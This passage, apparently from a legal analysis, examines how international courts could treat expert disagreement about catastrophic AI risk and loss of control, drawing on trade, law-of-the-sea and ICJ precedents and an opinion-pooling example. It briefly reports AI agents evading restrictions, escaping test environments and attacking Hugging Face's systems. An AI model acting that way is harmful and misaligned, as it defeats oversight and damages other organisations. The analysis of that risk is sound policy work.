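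Famous people's personal estimates are even harder to compare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, all taken from a list kept by a group that campaigns for a pause. Yet Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. He may have changed his mind or answered a different question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they don't all cover the same period or assume the same conditions.

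*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Each estimate combines one person's views about timing, technical difficulty, politics and much else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, consider these estimates too unreliable to guide policy because, in their view, the numbers make guesses look precise. An insurer can count past fires, and an engineer can use accepted physics to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but for AI catastrophe there are no past cases and no accepted theory.

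The probability estimates are not precise, but they show that a large group of qualified people, including some who build the models, do not regard the danger as negligible. That bears on what a government knew or should have known, and on whether an indication of risk is plausible. How a government should act when the estimates conflict is a separate problem.

### When it could happen

Estimates of timing have moved more than estimates of probability. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2024 survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap in 2023 was 69 years. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts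 cannot fully explain why people answer them so differently, so a government should hesitate to rely on either date.

Much of the present dispute about timing concerns AI that does AI research. If a model can improve its successor, which then improves the next one faster, progress could accelerate sharply, in what specialists call an intelligence explosion. In the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument for it likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. The idea has since become a research subject. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September 2026 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy on what happens if automated research triggers an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies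 and universities, found them divided over whether self-improvement would accelerate in this way and how soon.

The most discussed new evidence is a report of 5 November 2026 by four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's progress, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up the work but found it "hard to say exactly how much". A sceptic thought the report left out too much, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

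An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier, so doubling the pace is not enough. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* makes this point about systems that already propose and test changes to themselves, arguing that their results alone do not prove that general intelligence will keep accelerating without outside help. Limited computing power or slow experiments could also hold research back.

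Experts disagree about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier and reports that even people who fear such risks mostly expect them to be a few years away. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The sample is far too small to represent the profession, but the survey is the most recent.

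A warning that gives a date is more useful to a government but harder to defend. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will kill everyone by then. Each step needs its own argument. He also warns against multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps, since the uncertainties may be linked. For instance, a state that fails to prevent one step may also struggle to prevent the next.

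### Which measures would help

Someone who thinks a danger is real can still oppose a particular remedy. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% if it kept its current pace, and 34% if it developed more slowly. The share that preferred a much slower pace grew from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

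Bengio favours slowing the most advanced systems so society has time to prepare protections. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thinks that isn't enough, because the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and each could stop on its own.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, offers the most developed alternative. It argues that AI's effects will take decades to spread, as electricity's did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and under existing rules, so people will have time to notice and correct failures. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience, through better defences and institutions that can absorb shocks, to restricting who may build powerful models. They argue that such restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and leave society with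 a single point of failure. Kapoor accepts, however, that AI might give attackers a temporary advantage over those who defend computer systems.

That argument depends heavily on speed, because a government that could learn from small accidents over decades may not get the chance in two years. The incidents of 2026 partly fit the argument, since the agents did limited damage and outside investigators learned a good deal from it. But they also revealed a weakness, because slow adoption by customers does not protect against a model that causes harm during its developer's own tests.

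The MIT study found some common ground among its experts, who lowered their estimates for all 24 risks when they assumed that governments and companies took cost-effective measures, although five estimates stayed above 10%. Under Principle 15, disagreement about halting training is therefore no reason to neglect cheaper steps.

### Who has a financial interest

People on both sides have something to gain. A company that exaggerates the danger of its product may impress investors and win rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. A developer that expects regulation to cut its profits has reason to call the danger fanciful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

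She took part in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI. Palisade admits that the twelve people shown so far are not representative, since it approached its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept. Other cases fit the commercial explanation less well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to make his warning, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

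Other experts are also only partly independent. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start a company that builds an alternative to the language models he criticises. Bengio founded a non-profit to develop the safer kind of AI he recommends. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor have published books critical of the industry's claims. METR depends on developers for access to their models and staff, so critics doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, and a court could handle them as it does with other expert evidence, by asking each witness who pays them and giving more weight to claims that others can check. By that standard, the redactions in METR's November report weaken METR's credibility more than its relationship with Anthropic does.

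### Whether AI has an equivalent of the climate panel

In a dispute about climate change, a judge can turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel grades its confidence in its findings, and governments approve its summaries line by line, so they cannot easily deny them later. AI has two bodies with similar aims but less authority.

The International AI Safety Report is a review by a large international group of specialists that Bengio chairs. Its interim edition called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain" and reported that its contributors continued to disagree on questions "minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but worth attention because it would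 be so severe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, synthesizes existing research and does not claim to state the views of the governments behind it or of each of its authors. It again reports a range of opinion on loss of control and gives no agreed probability. One could not say that a host state has accepted its findings in the way that states accept a climate summary. The host could also object that the chairman is a prominent advocate of one side, although that objection is weaker because the report records dissent.

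A court could still learn a good deal from these reports, because the specialists agree on some of what they don't know. The interim edition found that researchers cannot explain, in terms people understand, how general-purpose models reach their outputs. This is a case of insufficient evidence, so the 2011 holding would cover any part of the disagreement about catastrophe that results from it.

The newer body has a stronger claim to speak for states. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its annual report is meant to bring together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's mandate covers only non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons. Governments do not negotiate its conclusions line by line,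 which protects the scientists from political pressure but also lets a government say it never agreed with them.

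## How courts decide when the science is contested

Expert disagreement can reach a court in two kinds of dispute. In the first, a host state bars its developers from training models above a certain size, and a trading partner whose companies depend on those models complains that the science does not justify the ban. The court then has to decide whether a state may act on contested science. In the second, the host state does nothing and a neighbouring state complains, so the court has to decide whether a state must act even though the science is contested.

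A ruling that a state may act does not establish that it must. If judges defer to a government that relies on a worried minority of experts, the same deference will protect a government that relies on the unworried majority. The burden of proof also protects both, because the complaining state normally has to prove its case. Any remaining doubt therefore favours the government whose decision is challenged, whether it chose to act or not.

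### When a state may act on a minority view

The best-known ruling on whether a government may act on a minority scientific view is *EC – Hormones* (1998), in which the WTO Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution was customary law. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle raised with any of six growth hormones. WTO rules required them to base the ban on a risk assessment, but the studies they cited had mostly found the hormones safe when used properly. The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment need not reflect only the majority view, and that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger threatens life.

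The Communities lost anyway. Their best support came from George Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel that first heard the case. He estimated that the hormones might cause about one extra case of breast cancer in every million women. The Appellate Body gave this figure little weight because Lucier had not based it on research into hormone residues in meat, which other scientists had studied.

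A government defending a restriction on AI could run into the same problem. The researchers who give probabilities of catastrophe in surveys are qualified, but few derived their number from studying the activity the government wants to restrict. The government would do better to rely on research into how particular models behave, such as the investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

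After losing, the Communities commissioned new research. In 2003 they banned one of the hormones permanently and the other five provisionally. The United States and Canada thought that this was still unlawful and kept their retaliatory tariffs in place, so the Communities brought a case of their own. In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body explained how a panel should review a government's use of science:

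1. Identify the science on which the government relied.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source, and that it is rigorous enough to count as "reputable science" by the standards of the relevant field.
3. Check that the government reasoned from it objectively and coherently.
4. Check that the conclusions are strong enough to warrant the measure.

The panel is not allowed to judge whether the government's scientists were right. The Appellate Body never applied this test to the hormone ban itself, because it found the panel's procedure unfair and could not settle the remaining questions on the evidence it had.

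Published research on how AI agents evade their restrictions would probably count as reputable science, even though experts disagree about what it implies. It would be harder to show that the research's conclusions support a particular measure. Evidence that agents sometimes break out of a test environment supports a rule on secure testing much more directly than a halt to training. The hormone cases also concern a special agreement on food safety and plant health. AI services would come under other trade rules with their own exceptions, so a tribunal could apply the hormone test but would not have to.

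### The sandeel arbitration

A newer case, between the European Union and the United Kingdom, is a better guide to how judges handle a disputed computer model. In 2024 the United Kingdom closed all its North Sea waters to sandeel fishing, to leave more of these small fish for kittiwakes and other seabirds, marine mammals and larger fish to eat. The EU complained under the two sides' post-Brexit trade agreement, which gave EU boats full access to British waters until 30 June 2026 and required both sides to base fishing restrictions on the "best available scientific advice".

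The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) came from three arbitrators. Their chair was Penelope Ridings, who also wrote the International Law Commission's paper on due diligence. Much of the argument was about a model of the North Sea ecosystem that British government scientists had updated. They used it to predict that a full closure would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7% in about ten years. The EU said that the prediction was too high, for several reasons:

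- The scientists had assumed that 58% of the sandeel catch came from British waters, but they had left out Norwegian boats. The EU put the right figure at 39%.
- They had not separated young sandeels from adults, although some birds mainly eat young fish that the boats do not target.
- They had treated all seabirds as one group and spread predators evenly across the sea.

The arbitrators accepted part of this criticism. They thought the missing Norwegian catches had probably inflated the result, and that a lower share for British waters would reduce the predicted gain from 7% to about 4%. But they found that the EU had not proved that the error made the method unsound. They were also not persuaded that the United Kingdom could reasonably have obtained the data on fish ages and predator locations needed for a better model. They observed that "it is always possible to highlight flaws in ecosystem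 models", and a rule that disqualified every flawed model would leave governments without a useful tool.

Both sides agreed that the arbitrators should not resolve the scientific controversy. The arbitrators asked instead whether the advice was objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous, and whether the closure was rationally related to that advice. They held that a challenger can succeed without building a rival model, but only if it shows very clear faults in the existing one. They also held that "available" advice includes advice that a government could reasonably have obtained, even if nobody had written it yet. The United Kingdom conceded a related point, that a state cannot in good faith plead precaution if it lacks knowledge because it chose not to look for readily available information.

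The arbitrators unanimously dismissed the EU's claim about scientific advice, the Permanent Court of Arbitration announced. The closure of English waters was still unlawful because British ministers had not properly considered whether it was proportionate. Their officials had counted the cost to EU boats, about £41 million a year in revenue, but had not weighed the EU's right of full access until mid-2026 or explained why the closure was too urgent to wait until then. The EU also lost its claim of discrimination and its challenge to the Scottish closure, according to Baird Maritime's *Will sandeels sink EU-UK fishing rights arbitration*. The United Kingdom had to comply immediately and report to the EU within 30 days, according to EU Reporter (2025).

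A government that restricts frontier AI may therefore be more likely to lose a case for ignoring other states' rights than for choosing the wrong experts. Timing could also matter a great deal. AI specialists disagree by decades about when a catastrophe might happen, and a government that said nothing about urgency would repeat the British mistake. The ruling offers little to a state that wants a reluctant neighbour to act on AI risk, because nothing in it suggests that the United Kingdom would have breached the agreement by leaving the fishery open.

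### The tuna order

The 1999 tuna order comes closest of any international decision to requiring caution on contested science, and the 2011 Chamber later cited it for its link between diligence and precaution. Australia, Japan and New Zealand managed southern bluefin tuna together under a 1993 treaty, with an annual quota for each. In 1998 and 1999 Japan also ran an experimental fishing programme, with catches above its quota, to find out how well the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand began an arbitration against Japan under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Before the arbitrators took office, the two countries asked the law of the sea tribunal for provisional measures, which are temporary but binding orders.

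In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Australia, New Zealand and Japan agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. A scientific paper filed by Australia put it at 7–15% of its 1960 level and compared it to other stocks that had collapsed. The states disagreed about whether Japan's experimental fishing would further harm the stock. Australia and New Zealand said the evidence showed that the fishing could endanger the stock's existence. Japan said the evidence showed no further threat, and that it needed the programme to estimate the stock's recovery more reliably.

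Judge Laing (1999), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, listed other points on which eminent scientists had given "diametrically opposed opinions", including the future number of breeding fish, the rate at which young fish joined the stock, how many juveniles were dying, whether Japan had designed its experiment properly, and whether anyone could prove, if the stock later shrank, that the experiment had not caused the loss. The judges heard one expert, John Beddington of Imperial College London, whom Australia and New Zealand called and Japan cross-examined.

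Japan argued that the dispute was scientific and not legal, and proposed that independent scientists settle whatever the parties could not agree within six months. ITLOS replied that the dispute also raised points of law. It admitted that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but found that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" and that measures were urgent. It then made several orders:

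- Each state had to keep its annual catch to the quota the three had last agreed, which was 5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand, unless all three agreed otherwise.
- No state could run an experimental fishing programme unless the others agreed or it counted the fish against its quota.
- The three states had to count the 1999 experimental catch when they calculated their catches for 1999 and 2000.
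- They were to resume negotiations without delay.

The judges approved the catch limits by 18 votes to 4. Australia and New Zealand had asked them to order Japan to stop its current experiment, but they did not, so research could continue within a limit on the total catch. Japan had already promised to end that year's fishing by 31 August, four days after the order, but had made no promise about the two remaining years. Laing noted Japan's argument that an interruption would reduce the scientific value of the data.

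A court might apply the same idea to AI. If it could not tell whether a line of research was dangerous, it might let the research continue below some limit on computing power while the parties argued. But the judges in the tuna case could set their limit easily, because the three states had already negotiated quotas and Japan had once accepted its own. No host state has agreed a comparable limit on AI research with its neighbours, so a court would have to invent one, and the experts would also disagree about where to set it.

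Laing thought that ITLOS had adopted a precautionary approach when ordering provisional measures, although its order does not use the term. He did not think it had explicitly reversed the burden of proof, and he could not say, on the arguments he had heard, whether precaution was customary law. Wollensak, in *The Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*, quotes Judge Treves's view that precaution seems inherent in the notion of provisional measures. Wollensak doubts that this is the right stage for applying precaution, and he points out that courts have the power to order provisional measures but no duty to do so. His caution is sensible, because judges order these measures so that a later decision will still be worth having, and they may do so without believing that the law requires states to be cautious.

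In August 2000 the arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction, because the 1993 tuna treaty did not allow one party to take another to compulsory arbitration. They also cancelled the provisional measures. A court had required three states to be careful for about a year, but nobody ever decided whether Japan had broken the law.

### When the claimant has to prove its case

Argentina found it much harder to win on disputed science in a final judgment. By the time the International Court of Justice decided *Pulp Mills* in 2010, one of the two Uruguayan mills had been running for more than two years. Argentina said the mill's waste was harming the river and had caused a large algal bloom in February 2009. It also argued that the precautionary approach in the river treaty required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless.

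The court rejected the argument about proof, so Argentina had to establish the pollution. The court compared the two sides' measurements itself and found no conclusive evidence that the mill had damaged the river or that Uruguay had not exercised due diligence. It also found the link between the mill and the algae unproven. Argentina won only on its procedural claims, which did not depend on the disputed measurements. Uruguay had failed to inform the river commission properly, notify Argentina of the plans in time, and finish negotiating before authorising construction.

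This judgment is the strongest authority a host state could cite, and the 2011 holding has not displaced it. Under that holding, though, the claimant must prove only that plausible indications of risk existed and that the government disregarded them, not that harm has occurred or probably will. A neighbour of an AI host state could meet that burden largely with published research and government records, without having to win the scientific argument that Argentina lost.

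A less well-known arbitration between Pakistan and India also weakens the case of a state that fears harm from a neighbour's activities. India was building a hydroelectric plant on the Kishenganga, a river that flows into Pakistan, and planned to divert much of the river's water. Pakistan feared for the river's ecology and for its own power plant downstream. The two states' experts modelled how different flows would affect the river and reached different conclusions. In 2013 the arbitrators held that India could divert the water but must always leave at least nine cubic metres a second in the river. They declined to take a precautionary approach and "assume the role of policymaker" by deciding how much environmental change was acceptable.

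The arbitrators had a particular reason for restraint because the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 expressly entitled India to divert the river. No treaty similarly limits a host state's duty to prevent harm by giving it a right to train frontier AI. Still, many judges would share the arbitrators' reluctance to make policy, which would be hard to avoid in a dispute over how much AI risk a society should accept. The arbitrators also addressed the uncertainty by allowing either state to seek a new minimum flow once the diversion had been running for seven years. A court could set a review date for a ruling on AI too, though seven years would be much too long.

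### How the climate opinions used science

Judges in the climate proceedings could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so they avoided most of these difficulties and did not have to choose between rival experts. In its 2024 opinion, the law of the sea tribunal noted that most participants recognised the panel's reports as authoritative. The International Court of Justice relied mainly on the same reports in 2025, after observing that the participants agreed that these were the best available science.

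Verfassungsblog's *Why Climate Science Matters for International Law* (2024) explains how the tribunal used the panel's own ratings of confidence in its findings. The tribunal treated findings rated "very high confidence" as matters of broad scientific agreement, such as the finding that warming above 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the sea. Where confidence was lower, the tribunal used the remaining doubt to explain why states had to take precautions. The judges could therefore take both the facts and their degree of certainty from a source the participants accepted.

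However, the tribunal said that states should weigh the science together with other relevant factors when choosing their measures. EJIL: Talk! points out that it did not say what those factors were. Both sides in the sandeel case accepted a similar principle, and the English closure failed because ministers had left out a relevant factor.

No body that assesses AI has the authority of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but a court could still rely on the International AI Safety Report as evidence that specialists disagree about loss of control. It could then find that science has neither established the risk nor ruled it out, without deciding which experts are right. That finding would not support a strict duty of prevention, but it may be enough for a precautionary argument.

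### When there is no agreed science

A court that needs to know more than this can appoint its own experts. Article 50 of the International Court of Justice's statute allows this, and in *Corfu Channel* the court sent naval officers to the Albanian coast to find out whether lookouts there would have seen ships laying mines. They concluded that the lookouts would have, which helped the court find that Albania must have known about the minefield. The experts answered a narrow question that they could test at the site. A court could ask equally narrow questions about AI, such as whether a developer's tests could have detected a particular kind of behaviour. It should not ask a panel of experts whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since the forecasting studies suggest that deliberating would not reduce their disagreement.

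The court has rarely used this power. In *Pulp Mills*, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented partly because they thought the majority could not properly assess such complex evidence without expert help. They also criticised the court's habit of consulting experts informally, where the parties cannot question them. Similar objections would apply to a private briefing on AI. In November 2024 the court's judges met a group of scientists from the climate panel before the climate hearings. This caused little difficulty because the participants accepted the panel's work. Experts disagree about AI risk, so whoever chose the experts for a briefing would largely determine what the judges heard.

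Impartial experts on AI would be hard to find. In *Continued Suspension*, the Appellate Body held that the panel had denied the European Communities a fair hearing by consulting two experts who had taken part in the international hormone evaluations that the Communities rejected. The panel was in effect asking them to judge criticisms of their own work. By that standard, a court could not easily appoint a prominent signatory of a call to pause AI, or someone who had helped to write a developer's safety assessment. This would exclude many of the people who know the most. The court might do better to appoint experts from several camps and question them together, so that each could point out what the others had left out.

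A court can also fill gaps in its knowledge by including an expert among its members. The Indus Waters Treaty requires an engineer among the arbitrators, and in the Kishenganga case a hydrologist, Howard Wheater, filled that place. For AI this would work only in an arbitration, where the parties can design the tribunal, and they would have to agree on an expert they both trusted.

When the parties bring their own experts, cross-examination can expose weaknesses that written reports hide. In *Pulp Mills*, each side presented scientists as members of its legal team, so the other side could not cross-examine them, and the court said that ordinary expert testimony would have been more useful. The court heard expert witnesses in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), in which Australia challenged a Japanese whaling programme that Japan said was for scientific research. Japan's expert, Lars Walløe,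 admitted that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set the number of whales to kill. His admission helped the court more than further disagreement between the two sides' experts would have.

The *Whaling* judges asked whether the design of Japan's programme was reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without trying to settle what good whale research looks like. They found the design unreasonable, and Japan lost by 12 votes to 4. *Continued Suspension* and the sandeel ruling follow the same general method, in which judges review the quality of a government's reasoning and leave the scientific dispute open.

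This method seems the most promising for AI, because judges can use it however deeply the experts disagree. They could ask whether the host collected the main warnings, looked for evidence it could easily have obtained, answered the best arguments on each side and gave reasons for the measures it chose. This would also fit the 2024 test, under which a state must "adequately account for" a risk. But a government could commission an impressive file and then do almost nothing. The sandeel arbitrators addressed that problem when they went beyond reviewing the decision-making process and examined whether the reasons supported the measure. However, they were reviewing a government that had acted and had left extensive records. A government that had never considered AI risk would have no reasons for a court to examine, though the neighbour could then argue that it had disregarded the risk.

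### What a claimant over AI would have to prove

A claimant needs less proof on some points to obtain provisional measures than to win a final judgment, because the judges have not yet heard the whole case. At the International Court of Justice, the claimant must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final decision. This plausibility test concerns the legal rights, unlike the 2011 Chamber's "plausible indications" test, which concerns the danger.

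In 2006 the International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request to stop work on the pulp mills because it did not meet the requirement of urgency. Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage, and neither mill was due to start operating for at least a year. The law of the sea convention is less strict, since it allows measures to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment", which Laing concluded need not be irreparable. He also agreed with Australia's lawyer that urgency concerns the activity that causes the harm, not necessarily the harm itself. On his approach, a training run due to start next month could be urgent even if the feared catastrophe was years away. But Laing was interpreting a treaty about the sea, and a claim about AI would more probably go to the International Court of Justice, if it could go anywhere. The United States ended its general acceptance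 of that court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either.

A claimant that established jurisdiction could easily show that mass death is irreparable. It would also have to identify a particular activity, such as a planned training run or release, and offer evidence that this activity could cause the harm before judgment. Forecasts about AI in general would probably not be enough. *Pulp Mills* took almost four years from application to judgment, so even a forecast of disaster within three years could be relevant to urgency, but judges would hesitate to freeze an industry for that long. The claimant would have a better chance if it asked for something inexpensive, such as notice of major training runs or independent testing.

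To win a final judgment, the claimant would have to prove the facts its particular claim depended on. If it alleged that the host had never assessed a plausible risk, it would need to prove the warnings, the government's knowledge of them and the lack of an assessment. If it alleged that the host's measures were too weak, it would also have to show what a diligent government would have done, and the experts' disagreement about remedies would help the host. If it wanted compensation for actual damage, it would have to prove that the host's failure had caused the damage, the point on which Argentina's scientific case failed.

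The host state's developers would hold much of the relevant evidence. The court said in *Pulp Mills* that a respondent should co-operate by supplying evidence in its possession, although the claimant keeps the burden of proof. *Corfu Channel* helps a claimant more, because the court recognised there that a victim often cannot obtain direct proof of what happened in territory under another state's control, and allowed it to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court has also required more certainty when the accusation is exceptionally grave, as with genocide. A host state might argue for that higher standard because the feared harm is so extreme, but it would be accused of poor regulation, which is much less grave than genocide.

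An advisory opinion requires the least proof because the proceedings have no claimant, respondent or burden of proof. The UN General Assembly could ask the court what international law requires of states when experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk. The court would need enough information to give a sound answer, but it could say what a state must do if there are plausible indications of danger without deciding whether such indications exist for a particular model. The 2011 Chamber answered conditionally in this way. Such an opinion would clarify the law for every host state, but each government could still reply that the indications it had seen were not plausible.

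## Whether disagreement lowers or raises the standard of care

A court that accepted the warnings about loss of control as plausible would still have to decide how much care the host state owes while experts disagree. The host would argue that the disagreement lowers the standard of care, and the neighbour would argue that it raises it. A more cautious judge might hold only that disagreement never excuses a state from a minimum level of care. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion offers some support for all three positions, but the Court did not have to choose between them because the climate science was not in serious dispute.

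### The argument for a lower standard

The host would rely on paragraph 283. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the Court wrote that the standard "will be more demanding for all States" where "generally recognized scientific evidence" shows that significant harm is highly probable. The host's argument has three steps:

1. A state owes more diligence when generally recognised evidence shows that harm is highly probable.
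2. Specialists disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so there is no such evidence of it.
3. A host state therefore owes less diligence over AI than it would if specialists agreed that a catastrophe was highly probable.

Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) attributes the "stringent" climate standard to the seriousness of the threat and the best available science. For AI, the host state can dispute the science. Cheigh's *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2024) notes that the International Law Commission also thought care should be proportional to the degree of risk.

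But paragraph 283 does not support the stronger conclusion the host needs, that it owes less than the ordinary standard of care. Without recognised evidence of a high probability, one reason for extra care is absent, but the host still owes whatever care the other factors require.

The rest of the paragraph is worse for the host state. The Court required states to "actively pursue" the information they need to assess how probable and how serious the harm is. It also said that a failure to act may not be a lack of diligence if a state lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it properly, but a country with frontier developers could hardly claim that. The Court did not mention disagreement as an excuse, although it may not have considered the point.

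The neighbour could also avoid much of the dispute by complaining about smaller harms. Paragraph 283 concerns "significant" harm, which is much less than a catastrophe. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, few specialists would deny that badly contained models can break into other organisations' computers. If the evidence makes further intrusions across borders highly probable, the host must meet the more demanding standard for those intrusions, whatever experts think about extinction. Some precautions, such as secure testing, would reduce both dangers.

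Cheigh considers precaution stricter than prevention, so he suggests that stringent due diligence may require states to take all necessary measures even when the evidence is insufficient. On his reading, doubt would not lower the standard of care. However, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the standard for climate change stringent because the risk was high and foreseeable. That reasoning is a weak basis for applying the same standard to a risk whose probability nobody can establish.

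### The minimum that disagreement leaves in place

The cautious judge's answer rests on the 2011 holding:

1. A state that disregards plausible indications of risk is not diligent.
2. An indication can be plausible even though some qualified people reject it.
3. Disagreement alone therefore never permits a state to disregard the risk.

The German *Wyhl* ruling and a European Union case about electronic cigarettes, *Pillbox 38* (2016), both support the second step. Druzin and colleagues quote the EU's highest court as requiring the legislature to act once it knew of "serious scientific information alleging the existence of potential risks" from a relatively new product. The word "alleging" implies that the information did not have to prove the risk. The case binds only within the EU, but it shows that judges can require a response to a serious allegation without first deciding whether it is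 true.

The host could object that this minimum requires almost nothing, since it could commission a report, note that the experts disagree, and carry on as before. The 2024 requirement to account adequately for a risk makes that harder, as does paragraph 284 of the climate opinion, in which the Court agreed with the 2011 Chamber that new knowledge can raise the standard. A government that examined loss of control in 2024 and never returned to the subject would have missed the incidents of 2026.

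The word "never" also needs qualifying, because a warning can lose its plausibility, as the collider warning did. The state may then disregard the warning because someone has answered it, not because experts once disagreed about it.

### The argument for a higher standard

The neighbour would rely on paragraph 275. There the Court said that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends partly on the probability and the severity of the harm "combined", and that the standard of conduct rises with both. The neighbour could argue as follows:

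1. The standard of care depends on probability and severity together.
2. While qualified experts disagree, a government cannot rule out the higher estimates of probability.
3. An AI catastrophe would be so severe that even a moderate probability of it is a very large risk.
4. The government therefore owes more diligence than it would if the experts agreed that the probability was low.

Druzin and colleagues similarly point out that governments take nuclear war seriously without assuming it is very likely. They add that people may have only one chance to get AI right, since they could not correct a system they no longer controlled. Paragraph 275 also helps the neighbour on timing, because the Court told states to consider the long-term risks that current activities may pose. A host could not exclude today's training methods from its assessment merely because the danger lies in later models.

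The second step is the weakest. When experts disagree, either the low or the high estimates could be right, and a government that considers only the high ones is treating the most alarming estimate as the probability. The Court did not say how a state should combine conflicting estimates.

The conclusion also depends on what disagreement is compared with. Disagreement is worse news than general agreement that the danger is small, so it gives the government a reason to do more. But it is better news than general agreement that the danger is large. The host and the neighbour can therefore both be right, because they are making different comparisons.

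### A worked example

Suppose half the experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.1% and the other half at 10%. The disaster would cause 100 units of harm. A safeguard that prevents it completely costs 2 units, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 2%.

To use that rule, the government needs one probability. Statisticians call the problem of combining several people's probabilities opinion pooling, after work such as Mervyn Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961). The two simplest methods give opposite advice here:

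| Method | Calculation | Combined probability | Expected harm without the safeguard | Worth paying 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 10%) ÷ 2 | 5.05% | 5.05 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | √(0.1% × 10%) | 1% | 1 | No |

Strictly, geometric pooling also averages the probabilities that no disaster occurs, then rescales the two averages so they add up to 100%. This gives 1.04% instead of 1%, which doesn't change the decision.

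Neither method is simply correct. The arithmetic mean makes sense if the government believes that one camp is right but has no idea which, since it then has an even chance of facing a 10% danger. It also gives the same total whether the government pools estimates of the whole danger or pools estimates of its separate parts, such as a cyberattack and an engineered virus, and adds the results. Geometric pooling can give a different total, but it has an advantage that the arithmetic mean generally lacks. If all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on what it implies, geometric pooling gives the same result whether the government combines their estimates before or after updating them.

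Now suppose that a free test could show which camp is right. A government that uses the arithmetic mean would reason like this:

1. Without the test, it buys the safeguard and pays 2.
2. There is an even chance that the test supports the 10% camp, in which case it buys the safeguard and pays 2.
3. There is an even chance that the test supports the 0.1% camp, in which case it skips the safeguard and accepts an expected harm of 0.1.
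4. With the test, its expected cost is therefore (2 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 1.05.

The test saves 0.95, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information.

If all the experts had agreed on 1%, the safeguard would not have been worth buying, and if they had all agreed on 5.05%, the government would have bought it. In either case the test would have had no value, because there would have been no disagreement to resolve. Disagreement therefore strengthens the case for the safeguard compared with agreement on 1% and leaves it unchanged compared with agreement on 5.05%, but in both comparisons it creates a reason to investigate.

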